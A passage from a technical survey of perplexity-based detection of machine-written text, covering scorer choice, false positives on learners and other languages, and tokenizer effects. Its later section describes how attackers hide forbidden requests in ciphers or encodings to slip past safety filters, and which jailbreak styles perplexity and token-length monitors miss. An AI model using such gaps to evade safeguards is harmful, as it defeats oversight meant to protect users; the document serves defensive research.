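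For one medical question in the experiments, Falcon-7B gave the human answer an average surprisal of 2.66 nats per token before the correction and GPT-4's answer 2.71, so likelihood alone wrongly made the human answer look more machine-written. After the correction, the figures were 3.35 and 2.99. The correction made Falcon-7B worse at predicting both answers, but it fixed the ranking because the human answer's surprisal rose much more.

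Adding a store of GPT-4's writing raised Binoculars' average over the eight commercial sources from 0.974 to 0.990, with the same Falcon pair as scorers. Fast-DetectGPT improved more, from 0.893 to 0.954, but that comparison also replaced GPT-J and GPT-Neo with the Falcon pair. The store contained no text from most of the eight sources, including all the Claude and Gemini models.

The unseen-source test on DetectRL was harder, because that benchmark includes paraphrased and deliberately altered texts. The store held text from one of four models, and the detector had to recognize the other three. The average F1 score for Binoculars rose from 0.74 to 0.91. With the correction, every result on unseen GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 text was at least 0.95, but the results on unseen Claude text were only 0.68 to 0.76. (Some of the improvement could come from the choice of threshold, since the corrected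 detector used one threshold throughout and the uncorrected one apparently didn't.)

A store of another model's writing can work better than a store of the source's own. On Claude 3 Opus, a store of Claude's writing gave an AUROC of 0.937, while a store of GPT-4's writing gave 0.975. The GPT-4 store was the best of the five compared for every source. The stores may also have differed in size and subject matter, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4's style is more useful.

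*kNNProxy* also gives a theoretical upper bound on the distance between the lookup's predictions and the source's, but the bound is far too loose to be useful. For Falcon's vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens and 1,024 equally weighted neighbours, the bound is more than 5,000, although the distance can never exceed 2.

### MOSAIC: pooling several scorers

Dubois and colleagues avoid choosing a single scoring model by mixing the predictions of several. At each position, an algorithm weights the models to make the mixture as close as possible to whichever model it fits worst. Suppose two models give tokens A, B and C probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). By symmetry, each model gets half the weight, so the mixture is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). A and C then each have a surprisal of 0.92 nats, and B has 1.61. A token with a high probability under either model is therefore less surprising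 than one with a low probability under both. Under the first model alone, C would have a surprisal of 2.30 nats.

The score compares this surprisal with what one would expect if a chosen reference model had written the text:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\log q_t(x_t) + \sum_v p^{\mathrm{ref}}_t(v)\log q_t(v)\Big]$$

Here $q_t$ is the mixture at position $t$ and $p^{\mathrm{ref}}_t$ is the reference model's prediction. A low score suggests machine text. Dubois and colleagues set the reference to the pool model with the lowest perplexity on human writing, so the operator needs some human text but nothing from the source. If no human text is available, they suggest using the largest model in the pool.

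A pool of two Llama 2 models and two TowerBase models averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on 11 sources from the RAID benchmark, none of which was in the pool. With Binoculars, the average pair from the same pool reached 0.84, and the best pair for each source also reached 0.96. Pooling thus did about as well as using the known answers to choose the best pair for each source. A mixture of just the two Llama 2 models averaged 0.94, so adding the TowerBase models helped fairly little.

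GPT-2's text was the hardest to detect, at 0.82. Dubois and colleagues attribute this to the text's poor quality, which raises its surprisal under every model in the pool. The averages don't show how many texts the pool misses at a usable threshold. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 77% of GPT-4's texts and 35% of GPT-2's.

Including the source model in the scoring pool didn't obviously help. When Llama-2-7B wrote the texts and was one of the four scorers, the AUROC was 0.986. A pool of four Falcon models reached 0.965 on text from Falcon-40B, which was in the pool. Dubois and colleagues call these results average for the method. They didn't repeat the test without the source model, so the effect of including it is uncertain.

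Pooling takes more computation because all four models have to process every text. On one data-centre graphics card, a thousand texts took about an hour with the Llama and TowerBase pool and about three hours with the Falcon pool.

### Glimpse: using the commercial model itself

*Glimpse* takes the few top token probabilities that an interface returns and estimates the rest with a decreasing curve. In the simplest version, each remaining token gets a fixed fraction of the probability of the token ranked just above it, with the fraction chosen so that all the probabilities sum to 1.

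In the earlier example of the word after "President", the third token has a probability of 0.11 and all later ones share 0.28. For the later probabilities to add up to 0.28, each must be about 0.72 times the one before it, so the fourth token gets 0.079, the fifth 0.057 and so on. The expected surprisal is then 1.90 nats. In one test with GPT-3.5 as the scorer, leaving the other tokens at zero instead reduced the average AUROC from 0.96 to 0.93.

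Estimating a model's probabilities more accurately doesn't always improve detection. *Glimpse* compared three kinds of estimated curve with GPT-Neo's real probabilities. The simple curve was generally the least accurate, but it detected machine text at least as well as the others.

The experiments used OpenAI models as scorers for text from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All the results below are for Fast-DetectGPT.

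| Scorer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J and GPT-Neo | 0.949 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.807 |
| Babbage, 1.3B | 0.976 | 0.897 | 0.970 | 0.808 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.977 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.924 |
| GPT-4 | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.982 | 0.895 |

GPT-4 was the best scorer for its own text, but GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage on ChatGPT's text, where Babbage, a much smaller OpenAI base model, did equally well. Text from other companies' models posed no special problem, as GPT-4 detected text from Claude 3 Opus better than its own.

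Operators can no longer use GPT-4 this way because its interface has stopped returning the necessary probabilities. When *kNNProxy* repeated the test with newer sources, only davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, was usable as the scorer, and it averaged 0.93 over eight sources.

Losing access to GPT-4 may not matter much for detection. In *kNNProxy*'s tests on the five sources from the original experiment, the ordinary Binoculars detector averaged 0.97 with Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, compared with the earlier 0.96 for Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-4 as the scorer. On GPT-4's own text, the Falcon pair scored 0.981 and GPT-4 scored 0.965 to 0.972, depending on the curve. Two small open models from an unrelated developer were at least as good at detecting GPT-4's writing as GPT-4 itself, though GPT-4's probabilities were partly estimated.

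## Which human writing does a scoring model mistake for machine text?

A detector that treats low surprisal as a sign of machine text is most likely to misclassify human writing that the scoring model predicts well. This includes texts the model has memorised, simple English written by learners, and writing in genres that are common in its training data. Reported false positive rates range from under 1% to over 60%, depending on the writers and the detector. Changing the threshold fixes some of these errors, but others require a different scoring model.

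### Famous texts

Training lowers a model's surprisal on its training data, especially on passages that occur many times. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on 11 human texts that language models have probably memorised. In the table, "surprisal" is the text's average surprisal under Falcon-7B-Instruct, and "expected" is the average surprisal Falcon-7B-Instruct would give to tokens drawn from Falcon-7B. Both are in nats per token. Binoculars flags any text that scores below 0.901.

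| Human text | Surprisal | Expected | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | machine |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 | machine |
| *Cosmos* series, excerpt | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 | machine |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 | human |
| Oscar Wilde quotation | 2.92 | 3.08 | 0.95 | human |
| *White Night*, excerpt | 2.69 | 2.81 | 0.96 | human |
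| "Wish You Were Here" | 2.50 | 2.59 | 0.96 | human |
| *Harry Potter*, excerpt | 2.59 | 2.69 | 0.97 | human |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, chapter 1 | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.99 | human |
| *Crime and Punishment*, excerpt | 2.88 | 2.91 | 0.99 | human |
| "To Fall in Love with You" | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 | human |

The ratio helped with "Blowin' in the Wind". The song's surprisal is almost as low as that of the "I have a dream" speech, so a detector using likelihood alone would score the two similarly. But Falcon's predictions for the song were confident, so the expected surprisal was also low. This put the song's score just above the threshold. Bob Dylan's unreleased "To Fall in Love with You" has three times the surprisal, yet its score is only 0.09 higher.

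The ratio didn't help with the Constitution because it corrects for a scorer's confidence, but not for a text that matches the scorer's top predictions more often than their probabilities imply. Suppose a model gives the next word of a memorised text a probability of 0.8 and four other words 0.05 each. The right word has a surprisal of 0.22 nats and each of the others has 3.00, so the expected surprisal is 0.78 nats (using the same model in both roles). A text that has the most likely word every time scores 0.22 / 0.78 = 0.29, while one that has it 80% of the time scores 1.

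The *Cosmos* excerpt is a different sort of error. Its surprisal of 2.39 nats is unremarkable, so verbatim memorisation probably doesn't explain its low Binoculars score. A plain likelihood threshold set to flag three of these texts would flag the Constitution, the speech and "Blowin' in the Wind", whereas Binoculars flags *Cosmos* instead of the song.

Eleven hand-picked texts can't be used to estimate an error rate. Hans and colleagues point out that flagging memorised text may be useful for catching plagiarism, but would be harmful when removing machine text from a training corpus. Changing the scoring model is unlikely to stop the Constitution from being mistaken for machine text, since most models trained on English web text have probably seen it many times.

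### Simple English and non-native writers

The best-known evidence of unfair errors comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL English proficiency test, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

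Liang and colleagues blamed the false positives on limited vocabulary and tested this by having ChatGPT change the essays' word choices. When it made the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average false positive rate fell to 12%. When it simplified the American essays, the rate rose to 57%. The second result is hard to interpret because the simplified essays contained ChatGPT's wording, so some of the flags may have been correct. The first is more convincing because ChatGPT's changes made those essays look *less* machine-written.

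The two groups of writers also differed in age and task, the samples were small, and most of the detectors used GPT-2. But the difference in perplexity also appears with a newer model. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) rescored both sets of essays with Llama-3.2-1B, a base model released five years after GPT-2. The TOEFL essays averaged 2.50 nats per token and the American ones 2.99.

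If the scores are normally distributed with those averages and the reported spreads, a threshold of 2.27 nats would wrongly flag 5% of the American essays and roughly 27% of the TOEFL essays. The TOEFL rate is well below 61%, but still more than five times the rate for native speakers.

In Czech, the same scorer gave the opposite result. Al Ali and colleagues compared 450 essays by people who had studied Czech for at least two years with 450 by Czech schoolchildren. The learners' essays averaged 3.48 nats and the children's 3.19. By the same estimate, a threshold that flags 5% of the children's essays would flag about 3% of the learners'.

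Al Ali and colleagues explain the reversal by two opposing effects. A small vocabulary lowers surprisal, but grammatical errors raise it, because a misspelt word breaks into improbable tokens. Czech has more complicated word forms than English, so errors seem to matter more there. Proficient learners averaged only 2.97 nats, which fits this account. (They were still slightly above native speakers aged 16 to 18, at 2.85, but with 29 essays in each group that difference could be chance.)

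Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on essays from a website where learners of English post their work, both as written and with the grammar corrected. It classed 99.67% of each version as human, so about one essay in 300 was a false positive. Correcting a learner's grammar could make an essay look more machine-written, because it removes the errors and leaves the simple vocabulary, but in this test the false positive rate was the same for both versions.

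Binoculars may avoid the bias because simple wording also lowers the expected surprisal. But the test had no native speakers for comparison and used different essays from those Liang and colleagues used, so it doesn't directly refute their result. Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias in three Czech detectors either. One counts words, another is a fine-tuned classifier and the third is a commercial product whose method is secret, so the finding is weak evidence about detectors that threshold a scorer's likelihood.

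A teacher using plain likelihood could lower the threshold to flag fewer TOEFL essays, but would then miss more machine text from everybody. With Llama-3.2-1B, a threshold of about 1.86 nats would flag only 5% of the TOEFL essays and fewer than 1% of the American essays. Setting a separate threshold for non-native writers would require knowing which writers are non-native. A score that accounts for simple wording, such as Binoculars, avoids this problem.

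### Other languages

An operator can usually tell what language a text is in, so a separate threshold for each language is practical. Tang and colleagues set a threshold for their CPD detector on English text, aiming for 5% false positives, and applied it to eight languages with Falcon-7B as the scorer. Each language had 6,000 human and 6,000 machine texts. The last three columns give AUROCs.

| Language | Human texts CPD flagged | Machine texts CPD caught | CPD | Plain likelihood | Binoculars |
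|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 11.8% | 70.1% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Arabic | 11.3% | 22.6% | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| German | 10.7% | 61.1% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| French | 8.0% | 79.1% | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Russian | 7.2% | 21.0% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| English | 7.0% | 70.4% | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Portuguese | 6.2% | 50.0% | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Chinese | 4.6% | 43.9% | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

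The false positive rate in Spanish is more than double the target and amounts to about 700 wrongly flagged texts. Some of the excess is unrelated to language, since English also missed the target on this benchmark. With a stricter threshold, the operator could avoid many of the false positives in Spanish and still catch a good share of the machine texts, because the AUROC is 0.89.

In Arabic, a stricter threshold would reduce false positives to 5%, but CPD already detects only 23% of machine texts and would then detect even fewer. Binoculars does worse. With an AUROC of 0.36, it usually ranks human Arabic as more machine-like than machine Arabic, and moving the threshold can't change that ranking.

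Binoculars beat plain likelihood only in English and French, which *VietBinoculars* (Nguyen and Akilesh, 2025) identifies as the main languages in Falcon's training data. A plausible explanation is that the correction requires the scorer to estimate accurately how predictable each token is, which it can't do in a language that was rare in its training data. For languages other than English, Tang and colleagues used only Falcon models, so their results can't confirm this.

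A scoring model can know a language poorly and still rarely mistake human writing in it for machine text. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars had few false positives in languages with little training data, but missed much of the machine text. They suggested that a pair of models that knew these languages better would detect more. In an extreme case of the same tendency, Binoculars scored random strings of tokens at about 1.35, compared with about 1 for human writing, and so firmly classed them as human.

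Nguyen and Akilesh kept the Binoculars formula but replaced the Falcon pair with PhoGPT-4B and PhoGPT-4B-Chat, two smaller models built for Vietnamese. When they compared Vietnamese news articles and literary works with machine versions by Gemma-3-12B and Sailor2-8B, the AUROC rose from about 0.76 to above 0.99. A new threshold couldn't have produced that gain. The new models also have their own tokenizer, designed for Vietnamese, so better training data may not be the only cause.

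The new scorers needed a new threshold, which Nguyen and Akilesh chose using about 83,000 news texts, half of them written by humans. On separate articles, a threshold of 0.87 caught 96% of the machine texts and flagged about 3% of the human ones. The original threshold of 0.901 would have flagged at least as many human texts, because the detector flags texts that score below the threshold. To keep the false positive rate to at most 0.06%, they had to lower the threshold to 0.70, and the detector then caught only 48% of the machine texts.

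### Academic, medical and legal writing

Scores vary by field even within one language. In Al Ali and colleagues' data, Czech texts from a corpus of mostly news and magazines averaged 3.30 nats per token, and GPT-4o's imitations averaged 2.14. Thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, averaged 2.34. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold of 2.7 nats per token, roughly halfway between the first two averages, would flag about 84% of these abstracts and 16% of texts by schoolchildren who are native speakers.

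Human Wikipedia articles were also highly predictable, at 2.40 nats, perhaps because Wikipedia was in the scorer's training data. But GPT-4o's versions of Wikipedia articles averaged 1.67 nats. By the same estimate, lowering the threshold to 2.0 nats would flag about 9% of the human articles and miss about 5% of the machine ones. A lower threshold works fairly well here because the scores of the human and machine texts have both shifted down.

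Elsewhere, human and machine text are harder to tell apart. *C-ReD* (Qing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Chinese text from nine source models without adapting the scorers to each field. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.93 on answers to questions, but only 0.74 on news and 0.73 on academic writing. Setting a separate threshold for each field would still leave many errors in news and academic writing.

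*DivScore* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) adapts the scoring model to medicine and law by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on DeepSeek-R1's answers to thousands of questions in those fields. Its score divides the adapted model's average entropy by the average surprisal that model would give to tokens drawn from the original model. A low score suggests machine text.

The test covered hospital notes, biomedical questions and answers, Australian legal documents and online legal advice, with machine versions written by four models. Across the 16 combinations of text type and source model, the average AUROC was 0.85 for Binoculars and nearly 1.00 for DivScore. DivScore's advantage was much larger at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where it detected 90% of the machine texts and Binoculars detected 26%. On Australian legal documents, Binoculars' AUROC was 0.38 for text from GPT-4o and 0.98 for text from DeepSeek-V3,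 so the field alone didn't determine how well Binoculars worked.

This comparison changes the formula and the underlying models as well as adapting the scorer. Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of adaptation by using their score with differently tuned models. Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's answers improved the AUROC by 7.1% over a model with no medical or legal tuning, and by 18.6% over one fine-tuned on human-written medical and legal text. Fine-tuning on human text from these fields therefore made detection worse than not tuning for them at all. This is what one would expect if predicting human writing better makes it look more machine-like, as it did for the perfect model of human writing in the three-token language.

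Chen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why adaptation helps. For a score that depends only on a text's likelihood under the scorer $Q$, it holds that the AUROC rises with

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_h\,\|\,P_m) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_m)$$

where $P_h$ is human writing and $P_m$ the source model. This would make an exact copy of the source model the best possible scorer. The three-token language is a counterexample, because the scorer with probabilities (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) separates human from machine passages better than an exact copy does. The expression leaves out how well $Q$ predicts human writing, which affects the false positives.

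The adapted scorer may have benefited more from learning to predict DeepSeek-R1's writing than from learning about medicine or law. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a version tuned only on medical answers caught 79% of the machine-written Australian legal documents, averaged over the four source models, while the version tuned only on legal answers caught 71%. Both versions had been tuned to predict DeepSeek-R1's writing.

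## What does the tokenizer change?

Perplexity is based on the average surprisal per token, so two scoring models that assign the same probability to a text can give it very different perplexities if their tokenizers split it into different numbers of tokens. The tokenizer also limits which models an operator can combine in a two-model detector.

### One passage, two perplexities

Suppose two scorers both give a 100-character passage a total surprisal of 60 nats, but their tokenizers cut it differently.

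| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 | 30 |
| Nats per token | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Perplexity | 20.1 | 7.4 |
| Bits per character | 0.87 | 0.87 |

A filter that blocks text with a perplexity above 15 would block this passage if it used scorer A but pass it if it used scorer B, even though both models assign the passage the same probability. A threshold copied from one scorer to another can therefore be wrong even when the models' predictions match.

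The remedy is to divide by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion as

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{|T|}{|B|}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

where $|T|$ is the number of tokens, $|B|$ the number of bytes and $L$ the average surprisal in nats per token. Counting characters instead of bytes gives bits per character, which *MDL-Calibrated Significance-Gain Pair Encoding* (2026) uses as its main measure because perplexity depends on the tokenizer.

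The same formula converts thresholds between tokenizers. Alon and Kamfonas's perplexity threshold of 997 equals 6.90 nats per token. If GPT-2's tokens averaged four characters, that would be 2.5 bits per character. A scorer whose tokens averaged five characters would then need a perplexity threshold of about 5,600 to match. This conversion accounts only for the difference in token length. The new scorer also makes different predictions, so the operator still has to check the threshold on real prompts.

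English text has about one byte per character, but other scripts have more. Khmer characters typically take three bytes each, according to *Apples to Apples?* (2026), so 2.4 bits per character is about 2.4 bits per byte in English but only 0.8 in Khmer. An operator who monitors several languages would still need a separate threshold for each.

Bits per byte can depend on the tokenizer, because a model trained with a different tokenizer learns to predict text differently, which can change the total surprisal. Dividing that total by the number of bytes only makes the units equal. Many papers call bits per byte independent of the tokenizer, but *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) lists this claim as a myth.

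The choice of unit can change how a single scorer ranks texts. Suppose one text averages 3.0 nats per token and five characters per token, and a text full of misspellings averages 2.5 nats per token and 2.5 characters per token. The misspelt text has lower perplexity but is less predictable per character, at 1.0 nats against 0.6. Switching from perplexity to bits per character could therefore change a detector's AUROC.

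### Rare text breaks into small pieces

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a training corpus into a new token. Strings that were rare in the corpus therefore stay split into several tokens. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits the three characters of the Chinese greeting 你好吗 into six tokens.

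Tokenizers differ a lot in how much text each token covers. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same mixture of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi with different tokenizers. The average token covered about 4.7 bytes with Gemma-2's tokenizer, 2.8 with the Comma tokenizer and 1 with ByT5's, which treats every byte as a token.

Splitting words into more tokens often lowers the average surprisal per token, because the later pieces of a word are easy to guess from the earlier ones. For example, suppose a five-word sentence has four words with a surprisal of 1 nat each and a rare name with 9. A tokenizer that keeps every word whole gives an average of 2.6 nats per token. If another tokenizer splits only the name, into six pieces with surprisals of 5, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 nats, the total is still 13 nats but the average falls to 1.3.

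| | Name kept whole | Name in six pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal (nats) | 13 | 13 |
| Tokens | 5 | 10 |
| Average per token | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Average of the least likely 20% of tokens | 9.0 | 3.5 |

The last row matters for membership tests such as Min-K% Prob, which use only a text's least likely tokens. When the name is a single token, it largely determines the score. Splitting it into several tokens makes the score less than half as large, even though the scoring model assigns the sentence the same probability.

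*Apples to Apples?* describes an extreme case in which a model trained on one language scores text in another language with a different script. The text breaks into so many tokens that its perplexity can look low, even though the model wasn't trained on that language. But splitting text into more tokens doesn't always lower perplexity, because a typo can break a word into pieces that are all improbable, as with "goodd" under GPT-2.

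Fragmentation also reduces how much text fits in any window that a monitor measures in tokens. A ten-token window covers about 40 characters of English at four characters per token, but only five Chinese characters at two tokens per character, the rate in the GPT-2 greeting example. Tang and colleagues' CPD detector has a similar problem because its short context is a single token, which can be a whole word in English but only part of a character in Chinese.

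### Monitors that use only the tokenizer

Fragmentation can itself be a warning sign. Some attackers hide a forbidden request in a cipher or an encoding that the chat model can decode but its safety filter can't. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) flags such prompts by their average number of characters per token, without running a language model. In one example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher shifts each letter three places along the alphabet, the passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

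The data were 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets, both as written and in five disguises: the Caesar cipher, Base64, binary code, reversed text and leetspeak (which replaces letters with digits, as in "l33t"). Each of four tokenizers had its own threshold, and every prompt below it was flagged.

| Tokenizer | Threshold (characters per token) | Overall accuracy | Estimated false positive rate |
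|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% |

The paper gives no false positive rates, so the last column contains estimates based on its other results. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for each of the four disguises other than reversed text. Those four tests used the same ordinary prompts and the same threshold, so the identical accuracy suggests that nearly all the errors were mistakenly flagged ordinary prompts. Half the prompts in each test were ordinary, so a 0.4% error rate means the filter wrongly flagged about 0.8% of them. By the same reasoning, it missed at most 0.6% of the reversed prompts.

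These figures may be optimistic, because Zychlinski and Kainan apparently chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. The filter worked much worse when they added ordinary Chinese and Arabic text, which also breaks into short tokens. They suggest using GPT-2's tokenizer to recognise these scripts first, but didn't test disguised text in those languages.

On the same English prompts, perplexity under three small models didn't clearly separate ordinary text from disguised text. This makes sense because some disguised text, such as a long run of zeros and ones, is easy to predict. The token-length filter would miss jailbreaks in plain English, because their tokens are ordinary. It might also miss the optimized gibberish used in 2023 attacks, because the search algorithm that produces it swaps whole tokens, many of which are long. Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test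 that kind of attack.

A tokenizer can also reveal something about its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced tests of whether a dataset was in the corpus used to build a tokenizer, and found that tokenizers with larger vocabularies are more vulnerable to them. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain that an otherwise rare string becomes a token only if it occurs often enough in the corpus. If a dataset repeats an obscure product name and the tokenizer has a token for it, that token may have come from the dataset. Their test measures how much of the dataset is encoded with such rare tokens and compares the result with that for tokenizers built without the dataset.

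This evidence concerns the tokenizer and not necessarily the model. Developers often reuse a tokenizer that somebody else built on other data.

### Two-model scores need one vocabulary

Binoculars and two-model Fast-DetectGPT need both models' probabilities for every possible next token, so the models must share a tokenizer, as Hans and colleagues note. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) states the same requirement for both detectors.

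If one tokenizer has a token for "dogs" and another splits the word into "dog" and "s", a model using the second tokenizer has no single probability for "dogs". Multiplying its probabilities for the two pieces doesn't always give the right value. Phan, Khisti and Ullrich (2025), in *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation*, give the example of Llama 3 with the input "111+11=12". The model will never add another "2", because its tokenizer encodes "122" as a single token. Multiplying the probabilities of "12" and "2" would therefore give "122" a probability of about zero, even if the model assigns the token "122" a high probability.

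Operators who need two models with the same tokenizer are mostly limited to pairs from one family, such as Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct. A few families share a tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that OPT reuses GPT-2's and Pythia reuses GPT-NeoX-20B's. But an operator can't simply replace one Falcon model with one that handles Vietnamese better, and Nguyen and Akilesh replaced both.

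Some detectors can combine models that have different tokenizers. DetectGPT's mask-filling model can have any tokenizer because it passes the scoring model reworded text, not probabilities. *SeqXGPT* (2023), a detector trained on labelled examples, combines GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and LLaMA by converting each model's token log probabilities into values for whole words. This works because SeqXGPT uses only the probabilities of the words in the text. The same conversion wouldn't be enough for Binoculars, which also needs probabilities for every token that could have appeared at each position.

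Phan and colleagues developed a way to calculate one model's probabilities over another model's vocabulary. If the second vocabulary consists of the first merges of the model's own BPE vocabulary, the calculation is exact and needs a roughly constant number of model runs per token. For two unrelated vocabularies, an exact method exists but can take exponentially long. Their approximation takes about half a second per candidate token, so covering all of Falcon's roughly 65,000 tokens would take about nine hours for each position in a text.

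Converting both models to predict single bytes might take less compute, and the methods of Phan and colleagues can do this exactly. The two models would then share a vocabulary of 256 symbols, and a detector could calculate expected surprisal over those. Phan and colleagues used their methods to train small models to imitate larger ones, and no published detector appears to use them.

### One text has many tokenizations

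A vocabulary usually allows many ways to split the same text into tokens. With the tokens a, b, c, ab, ca and cab, the string "cab" can be tokenized as cab, ca/b, c/ab or c/a/b. A language model gives each of these some probability, and their sum is the string's total probability, called the marginal probability. Monitors score only the tokenizer's default split, so they slightly overstate the text's surprisal.

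Nobody can calculate the full sum for a text of ordinary length. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counted more than $10^{267}$ tokenizations of its own abstract under Llama 2's vocabulary. Researchers therefore estimate the sum from a sample of tokenizations. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) was an early paper to do so, and it argued that the marginal better represents what a model can do.

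Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, measured how much the default tokenization overstates bits per character:

| Text | Scorer | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| News | GPT-2 | 0.3% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 0.5% |
| Twitter posts | GPT-2 | 1.6% |
| Transcribed speeches | GPT-2 | 2.0% |
| Transcribed speeches | BLOOM | 0.2% |
| French | BLOOM | 0.1% |
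| C++ code | BLOOM | 1.0% |
| Basque | BLOOM | 1.3% |

These differences are small compared with the ones detectors rely on. In Baidya and colleagues' data, typical human answers and ChatGPT's differed by 1.36 nats per token under GPT-2 Small, and an overstatement of 2% would account for about 0.08 of that.

The true differences could be somewhat larger. In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) found that a common sampling method, the one Geh and colleagues used, underestimated the probability of the non-default tokenizations in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Chirkova and colleagues used a different sampling method and checked their estimates against exact values on short sentences. Pohl and colleagues still agree that the default tokenization has most of the probability.

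The error can be much larger for individual rare words. Gemma's default tokenization of "tongueless" is tong/uel/ess, which accounts for 47% of the word's probability, while the more natural tongue/less accounts for 52%. For the invented word "Hypnopaturist", the default tokenization accounts for only 0.04%. Scoring only the default adds 0.7 nats to the surprisal of "tongueless" and 7.8 nats to that of "Hypnopaturist". In a 20-token prompt, the error for "Hypnopaturist" alone would raise the average surprisal by 0.39 nats per token and the perplexity by almost half.

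The problem also affects matched scorers. Geh and colleagues found that longer model outputs are more likely to contain a non-default tokenization, mostly in code and languages other than English. A detector receives only the text and tokenizes it again, so even the source model may score a different sequence of tokens from the one it wrote.

### Has anyone varied only the tokenizer?

No published study appears to vary the tokenizer of a machine-text detector or a perplexity filter while holding the rest of the scorer fixed. The tokenizer can't explain why OPT-125M detected ChatGPT's text better than OPT-6.7B, because comparisons within a model family hold it fixed. Comparisons between families change both the tokenizer and the training data, so some of Llama-3.2's advantage over Qwen2.5 as a Binoculars scorer could come from its tokenizer.

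In *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers*, Kharitonov, Baroni and Hupkes (2021) tested how vocabulary size affects membership inference. They trained small models with vocabularies of 611 to 18,336 tokens to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, then tried to identify the training examples by their low loss. The AUROC rose steadily with vocabulary size for all three model designs, and a larger vocabulary still increased memorization when the number of parameters was held constant. They suspect this is because larger vocabularies produce shorter token sequences, which models memorize more easily. But these models went through their data 100 times, so the effect could be much weaker in large language models that see most texts once.

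In *The Impact of Token Granularity on the Predictive Power of Language Model Surprisal*, Oh and Schuler (2024) trained models on the same Wikipedia articles in the same order, with 11 vocabulary sizes from 256 to 128,000, and tested how well each model's surprisal predicted human reading times. A vocabulary of 8,000, far smaller than most current models use, gave the best predictions. The tokenizer alone can change how well surprisal tracks human behaviour, but this is weak evidence about whether it also changes how well surprisal identifies machine text.

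Altıntaş and colleagues released 14 models that could be used to test the tokenizer's effect directly. The models have the same architecture, data mixture and starting values but different tokenizers. The researchers used them to measure how typos and unusual formatting affect answers to simple questions, but the same models could also score a set of human and machine texts so that their AUROCs could be compared. Differences in the amount of training text would complicate this comparison. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so those with longer tokens were trained on more text, from about 100 GB for ByT5's tokenizer to 471 GB for Gemma-2's.

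## Which model should score prompts in a perplexity filter?

Almost any language model gives optimized gibberish a high perplexity, so the choice of scorer for a prompt filter depends mostly on computation and false alarms. An operator who runs the protected model can also use it as the scorer with little extra computation. A small separate model is the obvious alternative, and even a table of token counts can work. How the filter combines the surprisals can matter as much as the choice of model. No scorer's perplexity separates fluent harmful prompts from ordinary ones. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited a perplexity filter on fluent harmful prompts, and it flagged none in 3,000 tests.

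### Averages, windows and thresholds

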